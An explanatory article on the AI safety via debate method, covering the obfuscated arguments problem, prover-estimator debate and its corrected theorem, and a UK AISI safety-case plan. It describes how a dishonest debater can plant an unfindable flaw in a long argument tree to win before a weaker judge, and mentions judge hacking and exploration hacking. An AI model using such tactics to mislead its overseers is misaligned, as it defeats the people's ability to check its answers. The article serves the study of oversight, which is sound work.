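# AI safety via debate: the obfuscated arguments problem and the attempts to overcome it

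## How debate is meant to work, and the flaw found in 2020

AI safety via debate is a method for training AI systems in which two systems argue about the answer to a question before a judge who knows less than they do. The judge picks a winner, and the verdict sets each system's reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that honest answers would win, so that systems trained to win would learn honesty. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that the dishonest side can avoid losing by building an argument so large that both sides know it contains an error but neither can find it. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem, and researchers still disagree about how badly it limits debate.

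Debate is one of several methods for scalable oversight, the supervision of AI on tasks that people cannot check unaided. Developers commonly train models on human ratings, but ratings are unreliable when the rater cannot tell a good answer from one that only looks good. For example, a reader who does not understand the science cannot usefully grade a long report on public policy or scientific experiments (Michael, 2024, *Empirical Progress on Debate*). Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, compare this to paying a physicist by how good the answers look to a layperson, which gives the physicist little reason to be careful, or even right.

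### One path through a large tree

In the 2018 game, both debaters see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They take turns making brief statements, and the judge decides who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. In training, copies of the same model play each other repeatedly, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go. A second model can learn to predict the human verdicts, so people need to judge only some of the debates. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate, and if training has worked, it could have defended its answers in one.

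Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In their example, two debaters answer a question about where to go on vacation, one proposing Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. Neither lists every consideration about beaches and temperatures. The full case for an answer is a tree of claims, each resting on further subclaims, and the debate follows one path down it. A judge could never read the whole tree. But if a strong opponent has steered the debate to the weakest point it knows of, and the judge finds nothing wrong there, that is evidence that the rest of the case is sound too.

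Counting prime numbers gives a more exact example of the mechanism. Suppose a debater claims that there are 9 primes up to 20, when there are 8. When it is asked to break down the total, it has to misstate at least one part, so it claims 5 primes up to 10 and 4 from 11 to 20. The opponent challenges the first figure, since there are only 4 primes up to 10. The debater splits that figure again and claims 2 primes between 5 and 10, where the only prime is 7. The judge can now check a handful of numbers and see that the claim is false. This small example comes from Barnes and colleagues. In Irving and colleagues' general version, the debaters argue about all the numbers up to 2<sup>n</sup>, and after n halvings the judge has a single number to test.

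"AI safety via debate" reports one toy experiment, which used an image classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from six visible pixels. The classifier was 59.4% accurate when the pixels were chosen at random. Two search programs then took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false digit it had to name in advance. The classifier sided with the honest program on 88.9% of the images.

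### The promise, and the condition behind it

The stronger case for debate came from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. Irving and colleagues let an algorithm H of this kind stand in for the judge. On its own, H can answer only questions in P. If one AI may offer a piece of evidence x, the reach grows to NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check. With an opponent who may reply y, the question becomes

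$$\exists x\, \forall y.\; H(q, x, y)$$

or in words: is there a statement x that convinces the judge whatever the reply? Let the number of turns grow polynomially with the length of the question, and debate reaches PSPACE, everything a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. PSPACE includes the exact prime counts above and perfect play in Go with a turn limit. So a judge capable only of quick checks could in theory supervise debaters exponentially more capable than itself.

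The theorem assumes optimal play, though, which can take a huge amount of computation. To play the prime game perfectly, a debater must know the exact number of primes in any range that comes up. The best method Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2<sup>n/2</sup> steps for n-bit numbers, or about 10<sup>30</sup> steps for 200-bit numbers. Their proof assumes the debaters have unlimited computation. They acknowledged this, called the results analogies, and did not expect practical systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. The hope, as Barnes and Christiano later described it, was that real models would have internal shortcuts for some enormous problems and could spell out for the judge only the part in dispute.

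### Debates between people over physics problems

Language models of the time could not debate well enough to test this, so in the second half of 2019 a team at OpenAI used people. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems. One asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. Two people who understood the problem debated it before a judge who did not know the physics. One argued honestly for the right answer, while the other argued for a wrong one. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

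Free-form debate did not produce reliable judgments. The first judges, recruited on the Mechanical Turk marketplace, rushed through the task, but smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour and could question the debaters were also unreliable. For later rounds, Barnes and Christiano screened workers from another platform, Positly. They accepted people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong, which selected for careful readers who would still find the debate problems hard.

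The dishonest debaters relied on a few tricks, and the team changed the rules to stop them. One trick was evasion, such as ignoring a question or pretending not to understand it. The new rules had each side state explicit claims, let the other object, and confined the next round to a single disputed claim. A debater gave up a small part of its score to choose which one. An honest debater who knows where the flaw is recovers those points by reaching it, while a dishonest one facing a sound argument keeps losing points because there is no flaw to find. Another trick was to say only true things that together suggested the wrong answer. To counter this, the team also let debaters dispute which answer the round's claims supported.

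Ambiguity was a harder problem. In a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, the dishonest side argued that once the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so water spills over the edge. "The iceberg" sometimes meant the ice alone and sometimes the ice with its air. The argument worked only by switching between the two meanings, and when the opponent attacked a step, the dishonest debater defended it using the meaning that suited it. The remedy was cross-examination, which lets the opponent ask what a statement meant by questioning a copy of the debater saved when the statement was made. The copy does not know which step is now under attack, so it must settle on one meaning or risk contradicting another copy. Humans cannot be copied, so the human debaters approximated this with teammates who had seen only the earlier part of the debate, or by backtracking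 and replaying a round.

Cross-examination also extended the problems debate can solve in theory from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose answers have proofs that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Without cross-examination, debate fails on computations whose intermediate states are too long for the judge to read, because a liar can describe them vaguely and fill in the details later. Cross-examination forces the liar to fix all the details from the start. The NEXP result, too, assumes that the debaters have unlimited computation.

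### An argument that is wrong somewhere

Each of these repairs relies on the honest debater knowing where the flaw is. Early on, the team ran into a case where the honest debater didn't know. Barnes was playing both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. If friction is ignored, the water must squirt equally far from both, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used the Bernoulli principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe would squirt farther. Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong but could not say which step failed. A judge might have preferred the perpetual-motion argument as a whole, but debate was supposed to spare judges from weighing two large arguments against each other in a field they don't know.

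The prime-counting game fails in the same way when the debaters have limited abilities. Suppose they can count small ranges exactly but only estimate large ones, and both know the true total for one very large range. The dishonest debater claims a total that is 8 too high and spreads the surplus evenly, with 4 in each half, then 2 in each quarter. These errors are smaller than the uncertainty of the estimates, so the honest debater can only guess which half to challenge. After ten halvings there are 1,024 small ranges, and at most about 8 of them have a false count. A guessed path reaches one of these less than 1% of the time. Barnes and colleagues described this as the "long computation problem" and left it open.

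An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false conclusion whose flaw neither debater can locate, even if both know that there is one. Barnes and Christiano add the condition that the honest debater must also be unable to convince the judge that, if the argument had a flaw, somebody should have found it by now. Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number that is the product of two large primes. Nobody has found the two primes. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) describes how an Anthropic researcher factored a smaller, 896-bit number from the same family. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* still listed RSA-2048 as unbroken on 1 December 2026.

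The judge asks whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors. The honest debater runs a primality test, which can show that a number is composite without finding its factors, and offers a proof that the test is correct. The dishonest debater picks a number X such that a factor seems equally likely on either side, then claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater cannot tell which to attack. If it could reliably tell, it could factor RSA-2048 by repeatedly halving the range. So the honest debater replies that there must be a mistake somewhere in the opponent's argument, and the dishonest debater says the same about the proof of the primality test.

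Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate. The proof for the primality test is fairly short, and the honest debater can explain to the judge that finding a mistake in it would be far easier than factoring the number. Failing to find a mistake is therefore some evidence that the proof is correct, even though failing to find factors is very little evidence that the number is prime. They worried about cases where the judge can't see such a difference in difficulty.

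A construction in formal logic shows how cheaply one can hide a flaw. Let F be a false claim that the dishonest debater has to defend, and let Q be any other claim. The debater asserts:

1. Q implies F.
2. (Q implies F) implies F.

A debater can argue for a false claim F by asserting "if Q, then F" and "if not Q, then F", which together imply F. An implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so the first assertion is false if Q is true, and the second is false if Q is false. Exactly one of the two is false, and which one depends entirely on Q, so the debater chooses a Q that both sides consider equally likely to be true or false. The debater then splits each assertion in the same way, with a new claim in place of Q. A true assertion always splits into two true ones, and a false assertion splits into one true and one false.

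So the tree has exactly one false leaf, however deep it goes. A tree with ten levels has 1,024 leaves. A judge who checks 20 of them at random finds the false one about 2% of the time, and a debate that follows a single path at random reaches it once in 1,024 tries on average. Any check that misses the false leaf favours the liar, who doesn't need to know which leaf is false. With twenty levels, the tree has over a million leaves.

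The recipe is looser for arguments in ordinary language. The dishonest debater picks a relevant subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say, and assuming it should make the answer substantially more plausible. The debater then defends the subclaim in the same way. After enough rounds, the debater either is defending something true or has made so many false assumptions that almost anything follows from them. Barnes and Christiano wrote that, as far as they could tell, they could do this for every physics question they had studied, and they published argument trees for problems about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string.

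This evidence is suggestive but fairly thin. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes said that the team had not robustly shown by experiment that the strategy works. They had written a number of such arguments, looked them over and judged that a debater could get good at producing them. They had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws, which seems the most direct test of whether an equally competent opponent would miss them. The logical construction proves that hidden flaws of this kind exist, but it does not show how often a debater can plant one in a real argument without the judge noticing something odd. Whether trained AI debaters do so at all is a separate question that requires experiments.

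### Can the rules screen such arguments out?

A reader of the 2020 post suggested having both debaters write out their entire arguments beforehand in language the judge understands. The honest debater could then quote any contradiction or unsupported step. Barnes and Christiano agree that this works and expect practical debates to look similar. But it loses most of the intended benefit of debate, because it covers only arguments short enough to write down in full. With enough computation to do that, one could instead have a model trained to imitate a human checker read every step, without any debate.

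Banning suspicious arguments looks more promising, but a ban strict enough to stop dishonest debaters would also block many honest experts. Obfuscated arguments tend to be long and to depend on every one of their steps, and honest arguments can look the same. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest argument trees for their physics problems, each had about 30 claims with less than half of the tree expanded, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single leaf to side with the honest debater. Another option is to ban arguments that differ from the way the debater actually reached its belief, but an honest expert who saw the answer through practised intuition also has to build a different argument for a layperson.

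The remaining option is for the honest debater to claim that the opponent's argument is obfuscated, and for the two to debate that claim. Barnes and Christiano consider this the obvious next step but doubt that it will help much. An expert's reason for suspicion is often something like "I have done many problems like this, and this approach always gets messy". The judge can't check this, and the argument may look fine to them. The dishonest debater can also make the same claim about a sound argument. The approach does work in the RSA case, where the honest debater can explain the difference in difficulty, so its usefulness depends on how many real disputes resemble that case.

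### Small arguments, robust arguments and learned intuition

Barnes and Christiano conclude that judges can trust an argument only if random checking would expose its flaws. This is true of arguments short enough for checking to find a single error, and of arguments that stay correct unless they contain many errors. For example, if a 1,024-step argument fails only when at least 100 steps are wrong, checking 20 random steps of a failed argument will find an error about 87% of the time. The chance is about 2% if the argument failed because of a single wrong step.

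Debaters who can solve only problems in P can make a judge trust only conclusions in MA (Merlin-Arthur). In this class, a prover called Merlin supplies a proof of polynomial length, and a verifier called Arthur checks it in polynomial time using random numbers, with a small chance of error. MA is widely believed to be far smaller than PSPACE, let alone NEXP. Debate may still let people verify arguments too long for them to follow unaided, but those arguments have to be small compared with the computation used in training. Barnes and Christiano think that many important decisions have no justification that is small or robust enough. An expert can often have good reason to be 90% sure of something but be unable to lay out, in reasonable time, an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step.

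They expect the same problem in iterated amplification, Christiano's other proposal for scalable oversight. In that method, a person splits a hard question into subquestions, an AI answers them, and the person combines the answers. The AI then trains on the result and takes on harder questions. The counterpart of an obfuscated argument is a split that includes subquestions the AI does not know how to answer. The final answer is then wrong, and nobody can tell a bad tree of subquestions from a good one without expanding the whole tree.

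Barnes told Filan that new rules had dealt with evasion and ambiguity but would not solve the obfuscated arguments problem. A later protocol, prover-estimator debate, was an attempt to show otherwise. Barnes and Christiano turned to learning the prior, also called imitative generalisation, which is aimed at knowledge that a model has picked up from patterns in data and cannot justify step by step. Barnes explained it with photographs of dogs. If every husky in the training pictures stands on snow, a neural network may learn that snow means husky. Imitative generalisation would instead search for written instructions that let people who know nothing about breeds label the training pictures correctly, and would also ask those people how plausible the instructions sound. "Grey, fluffy and like a wolf" and "there is snow in the picture" both fit the data, but the first is more plausible. People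 then use the winning instructions to label new pictures, and the model learns from their labels.

For a powerful model the instructions would be far too long for anyone to read, so debate would be needed again to argue over parts of them. Barnes did not think any version the team had in mind would work in practice. The instructions would have to be about as easy to optimise as a neural network and still make sense to a person, and nobody on the team knew how to write them that way.

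## The case that a new protocol can contain the flaw

An obfuscated argument works because its flaw can sit in any of thousands of branches that nobody has written out. One way to stop it is to make the debater write out every branch. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, proved that a judge can then settle the debate by checking very little of what the debater wrote. In 2025 they proposed prover-estimator debate, which again lets the debaters leave most of the argument unwritten.

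### Writing out every step

In doubly-efficient debate, one debater writes out a complete argument, step by step. The other points to a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The flaw can't hide, because an honest opponent can read the whole argument and test each step in turn. If the argument has T steps, the honest debater needs computation that grows only slightly faster than T, and it wins even against an opponent with unlimited computation. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the argument gets. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had in mind tasks such as drafting a legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions and nobody would pay experts to read every draft a model writes in training. (A later result on the judge's workload, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, assumes all-powerful debaters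 and so does not bear on obfuscation.)

Human judgements are noisy, so another version of the protocol works with probabilities. For example, in a meta-analysis of whether caffeine helps students learn, the first debater leaves out a study and predicts that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If the opponent challenges this prediction, human raters look at that one study, and the first debater wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

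Small errors in such predictions can add up over a long argument. The constant K measures how far a small error in the predicted judgements can shift the final result. The judge needs on the order of K<sup>2</sup> judgements, so the protocol saves work only if K is well below the square root of T. Because the constant factors are large, the protocol as written requires millions of judgements on the disputed step even when K is 1, though a practical version could presumably manage with far fewer.

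The main limitation is length. The theorems cover only arguments that a person could check in full, given enough time, and the debaters have to produce and search the whole argument. Barnes and Christiano had made much the same complaint about written-out arguments in 2020. Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed obfuscation in longer arguments as an open problem.

### Prover and estimator

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, use code review to compare doubly-efficient debate with recursive debate. Under doubly-efficient debate, a programmer would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any objection in advance. Recursive debate expands only the part in dispute. To keep that advantage, they changed the opponent's task. The opponent now only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true,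 whereas the older rules required it to pick out the false one, which an obfuscated argument makes impossible.

The debate runs as follows:

1. The prover answers the question. The estimator states a probability for the claim, and the prover earns a small reward if its answer fits that estimate.
2. The prover breaks the claim into subclaims that together are supposed to settle it.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim. These can depend on one another, for example "if the first nine are true, the tenth is false".
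4. The subclaim probabilities imply a probability for the claim above them. If this differs from the estimator's earlier figure in the direction the prover predicted, the prover wins an amount proportional to the gap. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses that amount.
5. The prover chooses a subclaim that it thinks the estimator has misjudged and says whether the figure is too high or too low. The debate moves to that subclaim, and the stakes go up.
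6. In the last round, the human judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and this verdict settles the prover's final bet.

If the prover bets that the estimator's probability p for a claim is too low, the prover wins 1 − p if the claim turns out to be true and loses p if it turns out to be false. The estimator loses whatever the prover wins.

Now suppose the prover defends a false conclusion with ten subclaims, all of which must hold. Exactly one is false, and neither side has any idea which. The estimator rates each subclaim 90% likely while holding that exactly one fails. The prover picks a subclaim and bets that 90% is too low. Nine times in ten it gains 0.1, and once in ten it loses 0.9:

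$$0.9 \times 0.1 \;-\; 0.1 \times 0.9 \;=\; 0$$

Betting that the figure is too high also gives an expected gain of zero. The prover can expect to gain only if it has some information about where the flaw is.

The dependence between the ratings matters because, if the estimator treated the ten subclaims as independent, its ratings would imply a 35% chance that all ten hold (0.9<sup>10</sup>). That would contradict its view that the conclusion is false, and the prover could exploit the inconsistency. If the estimator instead holds that exactly one subclaim fails, the conclusion gets a probability of zero, as it should.

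Splitting again doesn't help the prover. If it divides the chosen subclaim into ten more and hides the possible flaw in the same way, the estimator rates each of them at 99%, and the bets again come out even.

The guarantee depends on the estimator knowing whatever the prover knows. A prover that secretly knew which subclaim was false could gain 0.9 by betting that the estimator had rated it too high. When a reader raised this in a comment on the announcement post (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025, *Prover-Estimator Debate*), Irving answered that the two debaters should be the same model or similar ones, and that the estimator could also have access to the prover's reasoning or context. He accepted that the guarantee fails if the prover is a much stronger model than the estimator.

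### What the theorem guarantees

The corrected version of the theorem, from July 2026, has two parts. In both, d is the depth of the tree of subclaims and ρ (rho) measures how fragile the argument is.

Completeness covers the honest prover. If it can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is stable, its expected reward is at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}$$

against any estimator, however powerful. Soundness covers every prover, honest or not. For any prover there is an estimator, not too much larger than the prover, that holds the prover's average reward below

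$$\frac{\Pr[\text{the prover's answer is correct}]}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta$$

where η is a margin that the estimator can shrink by using more computation. A prover that is right about 90% of questions therefore earns roughly 90% of what an always-honest prover can secure. Soundness does not require the argument to be stable, so a dishonest prover gains nothing by making its argument fragile.

The proof of soundness relies on computational indistinguishability, an idea from cryptography. Two sources are computationally indistinguishable to an observer if no test the observer has enough compute to run can separate them noticeably better than chance. For example, the output of a good cipher looks like random noise to anyone without the key. In the proof, the observer is the prover, and the two sources are the true answers to the subclaims and answers drawn at random from the estimator's probabilities.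 If the prover can't tell these apart, it can't gain by betting against the estimator's probabilities, even if the estimator doesn't know which subclaim is false.

To show that such an estimator exists, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with one that assigns every combination of answers the same probability. They look for a test the prover could use to distinguish the estimator's probabilities from the true ones, adjust the estimator so that the test no longer works, and repeat. A standard result about this kind of step-by-step correction limits the number of adjustments needed, and each one adds only a small amount of computation.

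Nobody can run this procedure, because every adjustment uses the true answers. The theorem shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, but training would still have to find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that the prover always faces something close to the best reply. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, report that incentives went wrong when they tried the protocol with language models.

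### Stability and its price

Suppose the estimator's answer to each subclaim of an argument is wrong with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion those answers imply is then wrong with probability at most ρε, whether the errors tend to occur together or separately.

The paper gives the example of a conclusion about a drug based on what a majority of trials show, with ρ = 4. That value fits a case where the majority result changes only if the estimator misjudges at least a quarter of the trials. An estimator that misjudges each trial 5% of the time will misjudge a quarter or more of them at most 20% of the time.

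A conjunction is more fragile because every subclaim must hold. With ten subclaims, ρ is 10. If each has a 5% chance of error and the errors never coincide, the estimator gets the conclusion wrong half the time. Mathematicians call ρ fractional block sensitivity, which is roughly the number of separate groups of subclaims that could each overturn the conclusion. In the conjunction, each of the ten subclaims can overturn it alone, while the trials divide into four groups, each containing a quarter of them.

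Completeness needs stability because a dishonest estimator can divide a large error into small ones across many subclaims. Suppose the main claim is true and the estimator rates it at 60%, an error of 0.4. If the prover splits the claim into a ten-part conjunction, the estimator can make its subclaim ratings fit the 60% with errors of only 0.04 each, and by the last round the errors may be too small to matter. Stability with ρ = 4 would force at least one subclaim rating to be off by 0.1 or more.

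The protocol multiplies the stakes by ρ in each round to offset the shrinking error. With ρ = 4, the estimator loses as much from an error of 0.1 at four times the stakes as from the original error of 0.4, and as much again from an error of 0.025 a round later. The estimator gains something by lying in the opening step, where the stakes are lowest, but later loses ρ times as much.

Raising the stakes this way makes the guaranteed reward small. The estimator's size also grows as 2<sup>3q</sup> for q subclaims per round, because it has to represent a probability for every combination of answers. Each additional subclaim multiplies the cost by eight. For arguments with about 1,000 steps at the bottom of the tree, the formulas give:

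| Argument | Subclaims per round (q) | Depth (d) | ρ | Honest prover's guaranteed reward | 2<sup>3q</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority votes | 10 | 3 | 4 | 1/256 | about 1 billion |
| Ten-part conjunctions | 10 | 3 | 10 | 1/10,000 | about 1 billion |
| Two-part conjunctions | 2 | 10 | 2 | 1/2,048 | 64 |

Bets in the last round can be worth up to 1, so a guaranteed reward of 1/256 is a weak training signal. The estimator's margin η must be even smaller, and the resources the estimator needs grow as 1/η<sup>2</sup>.

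The protocol helps little with conjunctions. The 1/2,048 in the last row is smaller than the 1/1,024 chance of reaching a single false step by guessing. Prover-estimator debate improves on guessing when the argument has enough redundancy that ρ is well below the number of subclaims.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) arrive at a similar condition with a different method in *How to Avoid Debate*. They drop the second debater because they doubt that two models would have equal abilities and that one of them would be truthful. Instead, a single prover carries out a long computation that calls on human judgement many times, and the judge spot-checks it. This works if the result still holds when a small share of the judgements are wrong. If it holds with 1% of them wrong, the most efficient version needs on the order of 100 checks.

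Chen and colleagues also cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such single-prover method can work for every computation. If the result depends on every judgement being right, the judge has to check them all. Doubly-efficient debate avoids this because a second debater can point to the bad step. When nobody can identify that step, fragile arguments look hard to check efficiently under any existing protocol.

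### The correction

The June 2025 preprint stated a stronger result, but its main theorem defined stability incorrectly. The definition covered only estimators whose probability for each subclaim stays close to the truth whatever the answers to the earlier subclaims. An estimator's errors can instead be correlated. For example, it can assign a high probability to all the subclaims being true and the remaining probability to all of them being false. Each subclaim's probability is then nearly right on its own, but the errors occur together and can overturn even a large majority vote.

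The definition of ρ in the version of 23 July 2026 counts every pattern of errors. The preprint had required ρ to be 1/2, so that errors shrink on the way up the tree. Under the new definition, ρ can never be below 1 for an argument whose conclusion depends on its subclaims, because an estimator can always doubt them all at once. The honest prover's guaranteed reward changed from about 1/n, for a question n bits long, to 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup>. The computation the estimator needs rose from 2<sup>2q</sup> to 2<sup>3q</sup>. The corrected version also drops a theorem about building stable arguments from independent evidence. The protocol and the basic reasoning remain, but the guarantee is weaker and depends more on the kind of argument.

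### Does the theorem answer the 2020 problem?

Barnes praised the technical work in a comment on the announcement, but did not think it should much change anyone's mind about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive methods. She also found the paper's title a bit misleading. As far as she could see, the protocol did not solve the examples from the 2020 post.

Jacob Pfau, who has written with Irving on debate, asked why. He argued that if people had thought obfuscation lets liars win, a protocol that stops liars from benefiting ought to be significant news. Barnes replied that she had always seen the problem as completeness, because rules that screen out obfuscated arguments also screen out honest ones. An honest but fragile argument also does badly in prover-estimator debate.

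She pointed out that the preprint's definition excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. The corrected theorem covers these arguments, but with the tiny rewards shown in the table, so her objection still mostly holds.

Irving largely agreed with her. The announcement had left open whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. He added that stability is not enough, since the prover must also know the answers to its subclaims. Without that second condition, one could rewrite almost any problem algebraically to have plenty of independent evidence, but in a form no debater could evaluate.

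A year later, in a June 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Irving said of obfuscated arguments, "We don't have a good solution to this problem." The corrected version came out shortly afterwards, but the correction does not strengthen the result.

Barnes saw two ways the problem might be manageable. Obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct for arbitrary claims or because most things debaters know have a compact, stable justification. She conceded that the honest debaters in her physics experiments may have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Alternatively, a protocol might detect whether the debaters could find a flaw if there were one. In the RSA example, they could spot a bad lemma in the primality proof but not a false claim about factors. Prover-estimator debate does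 not attempt this, so its usefulness depends on how often stable arguments exist, which is an empirical question.

Pfau suggested studying this by having debaters who can see a textbook proof argue about whether the proof uses a particular theorem, before a judge who can't see it. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to argue from what makes a proof natural. Pfau found it unclear what independent evidence would look like in this setup.

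### Correlated evidence

The preprint's method for constructing stable arguments was to gather many independent pieces of evidence for each subclaim and take a majority vote. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warned that the protocol can't check whether the evidence is independent. A forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, works out what happens if it isn't. Suppose all the evidence relies on the same assumption, which is wrong with probability ε. Each piece is still wrong only with probability ε, so checking pieces one at a time reveals nothing unusual. But they are all wrong together, so the majority is wrong with probability ε however many pieces the prover adds. Even if the correlation between errors is only 0.01, any amount of evidence is equivalent to at most about 100 independent pieces. According to the post, no specialist has checked it, but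 the arithmetic is simple and holds up.

This objection no longer applies to the theorem. The construction it targets is gone, and the new definition of stability allows for errors that all occur together. In the post's example, the majority fails with probability ε, which is within the permitted ρε.

The theorem assumes that the subclaims, if true, establish the conclusion, which is hard to ensure in practice. Ten drug trials might all report a benefit because they used the same faulty measurement. An honest prover and a careful estimator would agree that each trial reported a benefit, and the judge would confirm it, yet the drug might not work. Someone has to notice the shared measurement and add it to the argument as a separate subclaim. If the whole case depends on that subclaim, the argument is fragile again, because a single error can overturn it.

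The judge's errors can be correlated too. Another commenter on the announcement asked what would happen if people systematically rated pleasant-sounding claims as more probable. Irving replied by separating two questions. The first is whether the answer would be safe if people evaluated the entire tree of subclaims, mistakes included. The second is whether training by debate reproduces that answer, which is the question prover-estimator debate addresses. A shared human bias can make the answer itself unsafe. Irving was particularly worried about this where organisations plan to use such methods to supervise automated safety research, since people like to believe that a new safety scheme will work.

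## Why the UK AI Security Institute backed debate

Even a strong theorem about prover-estimator debate would not show that a particular model is safe, because training might never find the winning strategy, or the model might stop following it after release. In May 2025, a month before the protocol's preprint appeared, the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a plan for working on gaps like these. The Institute, where Irving was then chief scientist, is a research body inside the British government that tests advanced AI models and advises policymakers on their risks.

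UK AISI started from the view that no known technical safeguard stays reliable once AI systems pass human-level ability. The team proposed to sketch safety cases for promising training methods. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Each sketch would leave gaps where nobody yet had an argument, and the team would turn those gaps into problems that a complexity theorist or a cognitive scientist, for example, could work on without mastering the rest. The team used debate as its worked example of this approach.

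### Honesty, and proofs about training

The team made honesty its first target because a deceptive system can hide whatever people would need to know to judge its safety. Many of the ways a misaligned system could do great harm also depend on deceiving someone. An honest system would be useful even if other parts of alignment remained unsolved. People could ask it whether a proposed action might cause harm, or have it do alignment research without worrying about sabotage. The team also expected honesty to be easier to work on than other goals, since researchers can define it fairly precisely and sometimes check it.

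Debate rewards correct answers, which is a more demanding target than honesty because an honest system can still be mistaken. The team therefore listed a formal definition of honesty among its open problems, hoping that the easier target would require less stability in the arguments and less computation.

The team wanted asymptotic guarantees of honesty, which are proofs that a training process meets a specification if it gets enough resources, such as training time, good human data and a large enough network. It saw these as a middle course between testing current models, which may reveal too little about far more capable ones, and full formal verification, which may be too hard to achieve. Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist who advises the Institute's grant programme, wrote for UK AISI that provable guarantees suit a problem whose solution "must be robust to optimization pressure". Training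 strongly selects for whatever earns reward, so it tends to find any weakness in a method.

The team admitted that it had no such guarantee for debate. It wrote that theory predicts debate and other scalable oversight methods will not converge even to approximate honesty, because obfuscated arguments can make honesty far harder than deception. The team was optimistic about getting around the problem but thought a solution might need strict stability assumptions. Irving and his co-authors were already working on the prover-estimator protocol, whose guarantee for honest provers does depend on a stability assumption.

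### The four claims of the safety case

According to the sketch, a developer who has trained a model by debate must defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the models to play the debate game well.
2. The game rewards correct answers, if the models play it well.
3. The model will behave similarly in deployment.
4. Correct answers most of the time are enough for safety.

Theorems about debate provide little evidence about whether models learn to play well. They describe an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither debater can improve on alone, but training may produce different strategies. A model might also avoid behaviour that training would otherwise reinforce, which is called exploration hacking. Standard learning theory guarantees near-optimal results only for convex problems, in which every downhill path leads to the lowest point, and training a neural network is not a convex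 problem. The team hoped for help from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, and from singular learning theory, a mathematical account of learning that fits neural networks better.

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, found that this gap exists even in simple mathematical models. Earlier theory mostly analysed debates in which the debaters already know how the judge decides. In the paper's model, the debaters have to learn this from one verdict per question, and they never see the right answers. Lechner and colleagues constructed cases in which opposing debaters can never learn to answer correctly, while two debaters who cooperate learn after a fixed number of mistakes. These cases show that a game with the right equilibrium can be impossible to learn by playing it, but they are artificial, so they don't show how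 often real training would fail in this way.

Obfuscation is the best-known threat to the claim that the game rewards correctness, and stability is the proposed remedy. The team expected most real arguments to contain at least one unstable step. For example, a debater may have to spell out a vague question before presenting several pieces of evidence, and if it gets the question wrong, none of the evidence helps. The team suspected that accidental mistakes do less damage than deliberate ones, so a protocol that only has to prevent deliberate mistakes could accept less stable arguments, but nobody had turned this into a theorem. The team also asked for experiments on whether obfuscated arguments emerge in AI debates.

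The same claim depends on the judge. People may be reliably wrong about certain topics, or a debater may find a wording that reliably fools them. A debater could then win by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right, which is called judge hacking. A reader of the agenda doubted that anyone could define the problem neatly, since every error is systematic in a detailed enough model. The team replied that a protocol could assume only that people are wrong on some small, unknown fraction of questions. It would then check whether errors within that fraction could change the answer, and report uncertainty if they could. The team conceded that this is still a big assumption about people.

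Even a small fraction of wrong verdicts may be too much. In ordinary online learning, where a learner gets feedback after each answer, a learner whose feedback is wrong 1% of the time can reduce its error rate to about 1%. Lechner and colleagues constructed debate problems in which every wrong verdict causes the learner to make on the order of d further mistakes, where d can be any constant. With d = 20, a judge who errs 1% of the time could leave the model wrong on roughly 20% of questions, however long training lasts.

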